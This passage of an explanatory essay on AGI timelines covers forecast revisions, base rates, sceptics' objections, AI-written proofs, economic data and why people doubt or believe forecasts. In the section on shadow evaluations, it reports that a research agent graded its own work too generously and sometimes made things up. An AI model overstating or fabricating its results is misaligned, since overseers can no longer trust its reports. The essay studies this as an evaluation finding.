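In 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to a later date because the group had corrected its forecasting model and lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers. In April 2026, the dates moved earlier because new models had continued METR's faster trend and coding agents had become much more useful. They moved slightly earlier again in August.

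These revisions don't look like Good's. Kokotajlo's median was 2029 in 2021 and 2029 again in April 2026, so the wait shrank from eight years to three. If it had stayed at eight years, his median would have moved to 2034. Lifland's median moved almost three decades closer. Neither man's date has arrived, so this record can't show that either is right. Shifts of two or three years within a few months are also a good reason not to rely on the exact year.

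### When a base rate applies

Bouchard argues that wrong forecasts about radiologists, cars and code give everyone reason to doubt larger claims. Forecasters who have missed several deadlines should indeed lose credibility, and so should the methods they used. But bad forecasts, including any by the 23 people on Keenable's list, have no effect on whether or when AGI will arrive.

Bouchard also gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2032, with technical arguments for why today's systems can't get there. Past failures alone couldn't justify such a low number. The simplest base rate comes from a formula called the rule of succession. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of happening every year and that, at the start, every possible value of that chance was equally likely. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next k years is

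k / (n + k + 1)

The field of AI dates from about 1956, so n is 70. The formula gives about a 7% chance of AGI in the next five years and 17% in the next fifteen. Someone could argue that the count should start in 2012, when the neural networks behind today's AI began to win major contests. Then n is 14, and the chances rise to 25% and 50%. The base rate therefore depends heavily on which years seem comparable to the present.

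In a reply to Bouchard, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes how implausible the present would have sounded in 2018. AI couldn't pass a science test for 13-year-olds then, and almost nobody took language models seriously. Seven years later, language models could pass doctoral exams and solve Olympiad problems. Byrnes concludes that nobody should be confident about how long a new approach will take. Bouchard answers that a lot of progress isn't necessarily enough, and that seven years of language models still hadn't produced AGI. Byrnes's example is a good argument against putting the probability of AGI soon as low as 0.1%, but it doesn't show that AGI is likely soon.

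A base rate is most useful when the old forecasts used much the same method as the new one. Simon had a few impressive programs and no measured trend, so his failed forecast is strong evidence against naming a date today because a new model seems impressive, but weaker evidence against forecasts that extend the trend in METR's data. Trend extrapolation did at least as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, although that comparison covered only a few years and a limited set of questions.

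Forecasters must still infer from test scores when AI will be able to do most jobs, and such inferences have a much worse record. Chess programs became world-class without becoming generally intelligent, and radiologists kept their jobs despite forecasts that AI would replace them. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, so nobody yet has a track record of correctly predicting when AGI will arrive.

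New evidence should outweigh a poor record when it would be much more likely to appear if the forecast were true than if it were false. Suppose that one in twenty forecasts like this one has come true, or odds of 1 to 19. If the new evidence is eight times as likely if AGI is close as if it is not, the odds become 8 to 19, or a chance of about 30%. If it is only twice as likely, because AI could do very well on tests and still be unable to do most jobs, the chance is about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on how often AI would produce such results without being close to general ability.

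## Arguments that general ability is further off, or would change life slowly

Some of the best-informed doubters think AGI will take longer to arrive, because AI can prove theorems and pass exams while still lacking abilities that general intelligence needs. Other doubters expect AI to keep improving quickly but think hospitals, courts and companies will take decades to reorganise around it, which could be true even if AGI arrives in 2030. People often confuse these arguments, for instance when they cite AI's small effect on economic output as evidence that AGI is far away.

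### Abilities that today's methods may lack

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) can't understand the physical world well enough to become generally intelligent. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, AMI.

LeCun explained his reasoning in Seoul in October 2026, as ifeng reported in *"AI Godfather" Yann LeCun: Next-Generation AI Must Understand the Real World* (2026). A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. This works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most information about the world is much less so. A model can assign a probability to every word that might come next, but it can't list every possible next second of a video of a busy street. LeCun therefore wants to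 build "world models", which would learn physical laws and causes and use them to predict the results of an action.

LeCun points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that can do a new task without training. The teenager needs so little practice because she has already spent tens of thousands of waking hours watching things move, which has given her something like a world model. The comparison supports LeCun's view that machines lack such a model, but it doesn't indicate how long building one would take.

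AI can also do some physical tasks without full general ability. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as already safer than human drivers, although no car can yet handle every road in all weather. The physical world also matters more for some thresholds than for others. HLMI and full automation of labour include plumbing and surgery, but the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold covers only desk work. LeCun's objection applies to that threshold only if desk jobs require a good sense of the physical world, as some engineering jobs probably do.

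LeCun's timeline is shorter than many people would guess. In October 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. A decade from then is 2034, well inside the 5-to-15-year window. He is less pessimistic about AI in general than about language models because he expects someone to find a better method.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning, thinks the main problem is that language models don't learn from experience. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they imitate what people would say and have no goal in the world to judge the results against. Companies normally release a model in a fixed form after training it. The model can read notes from earlier sessions, but this doesn't change the model itself.

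An accounts department might start using an AI on the day it hires a new clerk. A year later, the clerk would know which supplier always sends the wrong invoice and which manager prefers a phone call. The AI could use this information only if someone had written it down and the AI retrieved the note when it was needed.

Developers can work around the problem by giving models longer notes or training a new version on saved work every few months. It is unclear whether these methods can replace a year of experience, and the answer matters most for senior jobs. Sutton isn't confident that AGI is far off. In talks during the 2010s, he gave human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040.

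AI also needs far more examples than people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached a top rank in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, first learned from 971,000 games played by people, or more than 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. It then practised against copies of itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Today's language models can learn a new puzzle from a few examples in their instructions, but only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This need for examples is a serious limitation where they are rare, as in diagnosing an unusual disease. It matters less in programming, where a company can generate millions of practice problems.

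At a technology summit in Dubai in December 2026, Gary Marcus said that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding, and that nobody will reach AGI in 2027 (Anadolu Ajansı, *NYU Professor Predicts No AGI in 2027*, 2026).

Small error rates become a serious problem in long tasks. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. If the 99% AI can catch and repair half of its own errors, its success rate rises from 37% to 61%.

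Marcus's prediction conflicts with the AI Futures Project's November forecast, but not with a forecast of AGI in 2034. LeCun and Sutton have both given dates for AGI within about 15 years, though a listener who hears them described as sceptics alongside Marcus might assume that all three expect it to take many decades.

### Do models only recombine what they have seen?

Some doubters say that language models can't do original work because they only recombine their training data. Long-unsolved math problems are a good test of this claim, because they have no known solution for a model to copy.

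In November 2026, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely related to how prime numbers are distributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP at nearly the same time. This problem dates from the late 1970s and belongs to algebraic complexity, the study of how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. The result means that no method using only a reasonable number of these operations can compute a quantity called the permanent, even though such a method exists for the very similar determinant.

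A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many standard methods for finding approximate solutions are about as good as any fast method can be. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

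These results show that models can do more than repeat or lightly edit existing solutions. A great deal of human mathematics combines known techniques in new ways, so even if these proofs do the same, that isn't a reason to think models can't do original work.

The proofs are weaker evidence of general ability. Mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely, and a program can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can make many attempts and keep the one that works. VentureBeat points out that people still choose the problems, suggest the first strategies and work out what the results mean. They may need less training to do this than they used to, since a 16-year-old solved several smaller conjectures with an AI system she ran from her laptop.

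In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) responded to the October results by complaining that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or how often it failed. He thought the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of proof-checking software that wouldn't work outside mathematics. The November proofs don't settle which, because they are also in mathematics.

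Two tests in 2026 examined whether AI could do original work in a field where answers are harder to check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an AI agent works on the main question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and his colleagues chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely for one paper and design a fault detector for a type of neural network for the other.

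According to Huxiu's *Forget It, AI Can't Do Your Research Yet* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. It did all the engineering without help, ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a plausible literature review and noticed when it had made things up. But the authors scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agent settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't backtrack when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too generously and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. It left much of its time and computing budget unused, so a larger budget might not have helped much. Some experts thought better software around the model would fix some of these problems.

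*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar result. Human researchers had recently published a training technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked agents that had never seen the researchers' paper to invent a technique as good. Even with thousands of dollars of computing, the agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

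Both tests were small. The shadow evaluations covered two papers, and their graders had already spent a long time on the same questions, which could have made them harder to impress. Epoch AI used a single technique for comparison. But in both tests, agents were far better at running experiments than at deciding what to do with the results.

Kapoor and colleagues believe there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. The 2026 results show a large gap, but one round of tests can't show that it is growing. The group plans to repeat the evaluations with newer models. If scores rise from 2 to 5 over the next few rounds, ordinary progress could probably supply the missing ability.

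### "AI as Normal Technology"

Doubters who accept rapid progress in AI can still argue that society will change slowly. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything.

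*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. Narayanan, in slides of the same title, divides that spread into early adoption and adaptation, and illustrates the stages with software. Researchers invent large language models, and companies use them to build code editors. People who couldn't program before start making simple apps. Eventually software becomes extremely personalised, which could mean people have programs made just for them instead of buying the same ones as everyone else.

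Companies need time to make a model dependable and convenient enough to sell as a useful product, and customers then need time to learn how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, note that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after their release. Use of these models rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically.

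Adaptation is usually the hardest stage, because people must change organisations and laws together. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone can see how much the delay costs. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) gives the older example of factory electrification. Manufacturers had arranged their machines around one large engine that drove them all with belts. Electricity made a better layout possible, but only for owners willing to redesign their factories.

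Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades, even if its abilities keep improving rapidly. They therefore don't count a disappointing model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. In 2025 they expected the world to look much the same in 2027.

Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their views on AI research more than their views on its consequences. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that could improve itself, a possibility they had barely discussed. In November 2026, they and Bommasani announced STABL, a research organisation that will track progress towards AI that automates AI research. They now say they take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they still think people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than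 the technology does.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but companies must still test them on patients, which takes years. In their view, many people think no further about this obstacle, assuming either that superintelligence will remove it or that it is permanent. Kapoor and colleagues would rather ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

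People who expect faster change can reasonably reply that AI could help with its own adoption. A factory owner in 1900 had to work out the new layout herself, because electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. An AI that could do any desk job could help plan the reorganisation, write the new software and train the staff. This would shorten the stages delayed mainly by a lack of skilled labour, but it would help much less where the obstacle is a law, a union agreement or the time a patient needs to recover.

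Slow diffusion is also a weaker objection to forecasts about AI research. The company that builds a new model can start using it the same day, without waiting for hospitals or regulators to change. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore exist while most offices still worked much as they do now.

Some critics think the word "normal" hides how much the two sides agree. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan's comments as predicting gradual progress to AGI, or something very similar, over the next few decades. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but considers this the wrong question. Its main concern is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

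### What AI has done to US output so far

Economic data can show how far the slow process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe has gone. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres.

By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Yet Furman estimates that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because American companies bought most of the equipment from abroad and imports don't add to US output. Rising share prices also made people richer, so they spent more. Together, the construction boom and this extra spending raised GDP by about 0.6% and reduced unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

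These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, so a country could get a similar boost from building data centres that nobody used. Furman leaves out any gains in productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour. He thinks a small increase has begun, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

*Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Feng, 2026) reports rough productivity figures that Furman gave in July. US productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total, and he thought AI might have contributed about half a percentage point of that total. He expected annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to around 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

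Over 15 years, output per hour would rise by 25% at 1.5% annual growth and by 45% at 2.5%. At 10%, it would more than quadruple. Under Furman's forecast, AI would be an important technology, but most people would still recognise the economy.

Economists disagree about whether AI caused the recent growth. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies were starting to benefit from their investment in AI. According to this view, productivity follows a "J-curve", falling while companies learn to use a new technology, then rising once they have reorganised.

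Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the recent improvement in productivity growth probably comes from changes that began before generative AI spread (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). AI use is growing rapidly, but most companies use it very little or not at all. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that AI didn't explain the gains of 2024 and 2025 and that productivity growth had slowed again in 2026.

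National averages can also hide large gains at a few companies. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and become much more productive. If those firms produced a tenth of the country's output and AI made them 20% more productive, national productivity would rise by only 2%. Losses at firms still experimenting would reduce that gain.

Marcus gave a similar figure in Dubai, saying that about 90% of companies investing in AI get no return. He treats this as a sign that the technology is unreliable. Furman is optimistic because he thinks that the unsuccessful firms will learn and that companies use only a small fraction of what existing models can do. If Furman is right, productivity could keep rising for years even if AI stopped improving.

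These figures are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because systems that can't yet do most desk jobs would have a limited effect on output whether AGI was three years away or thirty. They are better evidence about diffusion, because they show how slowly most companies have adopted abilities that AI already has. Even the evidence on diffusion is limited, since Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strongest current models were available.

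### What would settle these disputes

The table gives one observation for each dispute that would change a reasonable person's mind.

| Disputed claim | What it affects | Observation that would count strongly against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can't learn enough about the physical world | The date, mainly for physical work | A robot controlled by a language model does unfamiliar chores in homes it has never seen, after a few hours of practice |
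| AI can't learn on the job | The date, mainly for skilled and senior jobs | An AI spends a year in one job and improves as much as a new employee, without a new training run |
| AI is too unreliable for long tasks | The date | Time horizons at 99% success grow as fast as those at 50% |
| AI does original work only where answers are easy to check | The date | Experts regularly accept AI papers in shadow evaluations across several fields |
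| Institutions will spread the effects over decades | The consequences | Productivity grows by about 10% a year within five years of AI passing the desk-occupation threshold |
| AI has contributed little to recent productivity growth | The consequences so far | Industries that use AI most pull clearly ahead of similar ones that use it least |

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or automates more than half of AI research. The best models are already close to meeting the first condition on METR's tasks, if a 50% success rate is enough. But an AI could finish a month-long software project and still be unable to learn from a year of work in an accounts department, so meeting that condition wouldn't resolve Sutton's objection.

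The dispute about institutions will take longest to settle, since the main test can't begin until a sufficiently capable AI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor have made two predictions that can be tested sooner. They don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think teams of people with simple tools are already close to the limit of what anyone can forecast. If AI beat the best of these teams by a wide margin, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about how far AI can exceed human ability, although hospitals and courts might still take decades to change.

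## Why the claim sounds implausible

Most people who hear that AI may outperform them within 15 years can't settle these disputes themselves, because they have never tried METR's tasks or seen a company's unreleased models. They have to decide how far someone else's word should change their minds.

Some people find the claim easy to believe. *Public opinion on AI safety* summarises a 2023 Sentience Institute survey in which the median American adult expected human-level AI in five years. Others find the claim absurd, and many of them are following rules of thumb that usually work well for busy people.

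### How far one person's word should move a listener

A listener can treat what someone says as evidence and update the odds in the usual way:

prior odds × strength of evidence = new odds

The prior odds are the odds the listener gave the claim before the conversation. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that AGI is close, which is odds of 2 to 98. An independent researcher tells her that it is. She thinks such a researcher would say this 50% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The testimony is five times as likely if the claim is true, so her odds rise to 10 to 98, or about 9%. Suppose she instead hears the claim from someone selling AI, who would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false.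 That testimony is only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so her estimate rises only to about 3%.

These figures are invented, but they show how someone can listen carefully, reason correctly and still think the claim is probably false. The result also depends heavily on how likely the listener thought the claim was beforehand.

| Belief before | After testimony 1.5 times likelier if true | After testimony 5 times likelier if true |
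|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 3% | 9% |
| 20% | 27% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |

Two people can therefore hear the same talk, trust the speaker equally and leave with beliefs of 9% and 56%.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came close to testing this in a March 2024 experiment, reported in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group got no date. Together, the three groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but nearer dates generally didn't add to the concern. None of the dates changed support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

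According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss when the dates were considered separately. Menon and Zhang suggest that this date may have seemed more credible, but they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Their explanation would fit the odds model. If someone gives the 2026 date a 0.1% chance and the 2060 date a 20% chance, the researcher's testimony adds less than half a percentage point to the first and 36 points to the second. However, a significant result in only one of the three groups doesn't show that the groups differed from each other.

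No similar experiment supports most of the other explanations for disbelief. They come from research on other subjects, or from essays.

### Picturing growth as a straight line

People tend to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it doubles repeatedly. Psychologists and economists call this exponential growth bias. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 4 after two doublings, and someone who draws a straight line through those two points expects it to keep rising by 1.5 per doubling period.

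| Doublings | Actual size | Size on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 31 |

The same mistake would have a huge effect on an AI forecast. METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. If it doubles every four months, it will reach six hours in eight months and a work year in three and a half years. Someone who extends a straight line from the first two doublings would expect it to take almost 300 years to reach a work year.

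In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar give an example in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so the series reaches about 22,000 five years later. Most people in the 1975 experiment answered as if the exponent were a fifth of its true size, which would give a prediction of roughly 400, though a second factor that varied between people moved individual answers up or down. They did even worse with graphs, using only about a twenty-fifth of the exponent.

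The bias also seems to affect decisions about money. People with this bias underestimate both the interest rate on a loan and the future value of an investment. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after accounting for many other differences between them.

People's estimates of exponential growth depend on how the growth is described. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated the spread of a disease. When told that it grew by 26% a day, they gave a median answer of 15,000, but the correct answer was almost a million. When told that it doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate, they gave a median answer of 256,000. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people also did much better with shrinking series, which about a quarter of their participants extended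 correctly.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth, but it does not test whether this is why they doubt the forecasts. The comparison needs care because Timmers and Wagenaar told their participants to assume that nothing would stop the trend, and nobody can promise that about AI. Progress could slow if AI companies run out of money or chips, just as an epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect. A listener who expects progress to slow may still understand exponential growth. A speaker could check by asking her where the trend would lead if nothing stopped it.

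### Resemblance to science fiction and prophecy

For most of the last century, machines that could outthink people existed only in fiction, and a listener who knows them from films may treat the forecast as fiction too. Doubt is a reasonable starting point, because most inventions in science fiction never get built. But a few do, so the resemblance to fiction is not enough reason to dismiss the forecast. Jules Verne wrote about three men travelling around the Moon about a century before three American astronauts did it.

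Some forecasters also warn that AI could kill everyone, which makes them sound like doomsday prophets. Suppose a listener knows of 100 prophecies that gave a date for the end of the world, all of them wrong. The rule of succession, used earlier to estimate a base rate for AGI, gives the next one about a 1% chance of being right, close to the 2% in the example. This record is slightly biased against such predictions, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

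But a forecast that AI will do most desk work by 2035 isn't a prediction of the end of the world, though it may mean the end of some careers. People can also check it before the deadline against measurements such as METR's time horizons. Someone who hears about AGI and extinction in the same speech could easily reject both for a reason that applies only to extinction.

Nobody seems to have measured how much these resemblances reduce belief in AI forecasts. They don't lead everyone to dismiss the danger, since 73% of Americans surveyed in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

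### When everyone else seems calm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, describes the results in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student responded only 10% of the time.

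If three students each had an independent 75% chance of responding, at least one would respond 98% of the time. At least one student responded in only three out of eight groups, so the students must have been influencing one another.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each tried to appear calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only people doing the same. In his view, a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that nothing similar will happen before AGI arrives, so people waiting for a clear signal will wait too long.

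A listener who looks around her office for signs that AGI is close will probably see colleagues paying into their pensions as usual. Their calm is some evidence that AGI is not close. If they were half as likely to be calm with AGI close as with AGI far away, seeing them calm would lower her probability that it is close from 2% to about 1%. But if each colleague is calm only because the others are, a hundred calm colleagues are little more evidence than one.

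Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, disputes Yudkowsky's account of alarms. Grace (2021) points to a filmed rerun of the experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace agrees that embarrassment may make people slower to act, but she thinks concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking foolish by speaking early.

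She also mentions that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people who see others relaxing don't recognise the danger. Someone who privately believes an AI forecast but keeps quiet needs permission to speak, while someone who has concluded from her colleagues' behaviour that nothing is happening needs evidence. The experiment covered only a few minutes in a smoky room, so it can't show which kind of person is more common when a forecast spans many years.

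The reaction to METR's November assessment of Anthropic could fit either account. Mowshowitz complains that many people who brought their forecasts forward after it should have done so months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been open about their internal pace. METR may have made these people comfortable saying what they already suspected, or they may have trusted METR more than a company with something to sell.

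### Suspicion of people who profit

Distrust of AI companies is common. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in 2023 only 23% of American adults trusted these companies to put safety ahead of profits. Even frightening forecasts can sound like advertising. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can help sell AI by making it seem extraordinarily powerful.

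In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes three versions of this suspicion. Some critics think the warnings are meant to make the product sound impressive, and others think they distract from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular version is that big companies want regulations that would shut out their competitors. Alexander calls all three clearly false.

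His best evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, who have less to gain. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that companies didn't invent the worry, but much weaker evidence for a near date, because a researcher could give the same answer while expecting AGI in 2080.

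Alexander also points out that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, which makes it more likely that they mean what they say. But a person who held a view before the recent evidence existed might go on holding it whatever the evidence showed, so a listener can learn almost as little from sincere testimony as from a sales pitch.

A listener who completely distrusts the speaker should ignore the testimony rather than count it as evidence against the claim. If a salesman would say that AGI is close whether or not it was, the strength of his testimony is 1 and she should stay at 2%. She should go lower only if he would be less likely to say it when it was true, which is hard to imagine for someone selling AI.

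The people with the most to gain are often also the best informed. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, note that the large AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later models months in advance. Listeners who discount everything these companies say would therefore lose some of the best information available. An outside evaluator such as METR can help, but only to the extent that the company lets it publish its findings.

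### Judging AI by the products people use

VandeHei and Allen contrast two imaginary people. A mid-career manager uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails, finds it useful on some days and disappointing on others, and doesn't understand the hype. A data scientist at Anthropic watches the newest models improve all day, then spends evenings and weekends talking about them with people who are equally absorbed. The two could disagree about AI's future largely because they have used different AI systems.

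The manager's experience also goes out of date quickly. If she last tried a chatbot a year ago and time horizons double every four months, the best current models can handle tasks eight times as long as the best models could then. If they double every seven months, the tasks are a little over three times as long. She could be further behind if she used a free or older product.

But her experience shows her how useful AI is in her own job, which METR's chart mostly leaves out. Naam compared METR's trend with real work at OpenAI and Google and found a large gap, and a manager who has watched AI misunderstand a simple request may have noticed the same gap. She would be wrong to assume that next year's AI will make the same mistakes. Someone amazed by a demonstration can make the opposite error, by assuming that AI can do everything else just as well.

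The manager and data scientist in VandeHei and Allen's newspaper-style column are sketches, so they illustrate this explanation but don't test it. Researchers could test it by asking people when they expect AGI, giving them a few weeks with the best available model, and then asking again.

### Refusing to be argued into strange conclusions

Sometimes a listener can't find anything wrong with the argument and still doesn't believe it. Alexander (2019) defends this reaction in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a lightly edited repost of his 2013 essay. The original version begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't hire people with "the basic skill of believing arguments". The friend thought people should accept the conclusion of a valid argument even when they didn't like it. In the repost, Alexander recalls agreeing at first and then realising hours later that this would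 be a terrible idea.

Alexander argues that a clever speaker can make almost anything sound convincing to someone who doesn't know the subject. He experienced this when reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world. Velikovsky's books convinced him, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field he couldn't judge, feeling convinced by an argument was very little evidence that it was right.

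The odds model supports him. Suppose a listener would find the argument for AGI convincing 90% of the time if it were sound and 80% of the time if it were not. Then being convinced should raise her probability only from 2% to 2.2%. A specialist who would be convinced by a sound argument equally often, but by an unsound one only 20% of the time, should go from 2% to more than 8%. The listener and the specialist should therefore respond differently to the same argument, even if neither can find a flaw in it.

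*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that short readings about AI risk did not significantly change the beliefs of people with at least a year of work experience in machine learning or a master's-level understanding of it. These participants were better placed than most to judge what they read. The result shows that a short argument can have little effect, but it doesn't show that the participants were using Alexander's rule. They might have already known the arguments or found them weak. The readings were also about AI's dangers rather than when AGI will arrive.

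The rule protects people from cults and bad investments, but someone who follows it will also reject strange conclusions that are true, and a better argument won't persuade her. She could still change her mind if the people making the argument also made predictions that she could check and that came true.

### Why believers believe

People who expect AGI soon also have reasons for believing it that have little to do with the evidence. Many chose their careers because they thought AI would become powerful, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may therefore include too many optimists. People who think the idea is nonsense are also less likely to answer such surveys. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's poll, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

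Müller and Bostrom tried to find out how much such refusals mattered. They sent personal emails to 28 people who hadn't replied, urging them to respond, but only three did. All three expected human-level machines earlier than their group's average, and two expected them earlier than its median. A large bias towards optimists would have produced later dates from these people, but three answers are far too few to rule one out, and someone as dismissive as Dreyfus would probably have ignored the second request too.

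Believers can become too confident when everyone around them agrees, just as doubters can become too relaxed around calm people. Suppose ten friends each tell a listener that AGI is close, and each is 1.5 times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. If the friends reached their views independently, the listener's probability that AGI is close should rise from 2% to 54%. If all ten are repeating the same chart, it should rise only to about 3%. AI researchers who spend their evenings with each other could easily count one piece of evidence ten times. Mowshowitz, who himself thinks superintelligence in 2027 is possible, worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome.

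Money can influence people on both sides. An Anthropic employee with shares in the company benefits if investors expect AGI soon. Yann LeCun's company is building an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think those models are a dead end. Researchers and writers without a company still have reputations and audiences, which can suffer if they admit that they have been wrong for years.

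The idea of living at a turning point in history is also appealing, because it can make a person's work seem more important and their knowledge more valuable. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, suggests that people like discussing timelines partly because they want to have the right answer and because it feels like a game. She shares many of the fears of the people she describes, so her view is harder to dismiss as an insult from an outsider, but it is still one person's impression.

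What people want may also affect what they think is true. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that participants who wanted AGI built as fast as possible held different technical beliefs from those who never wanted it built. Their technical beliefs might have shaped what they wanted, or they might have adopted beliefs that suited what they already wanted. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

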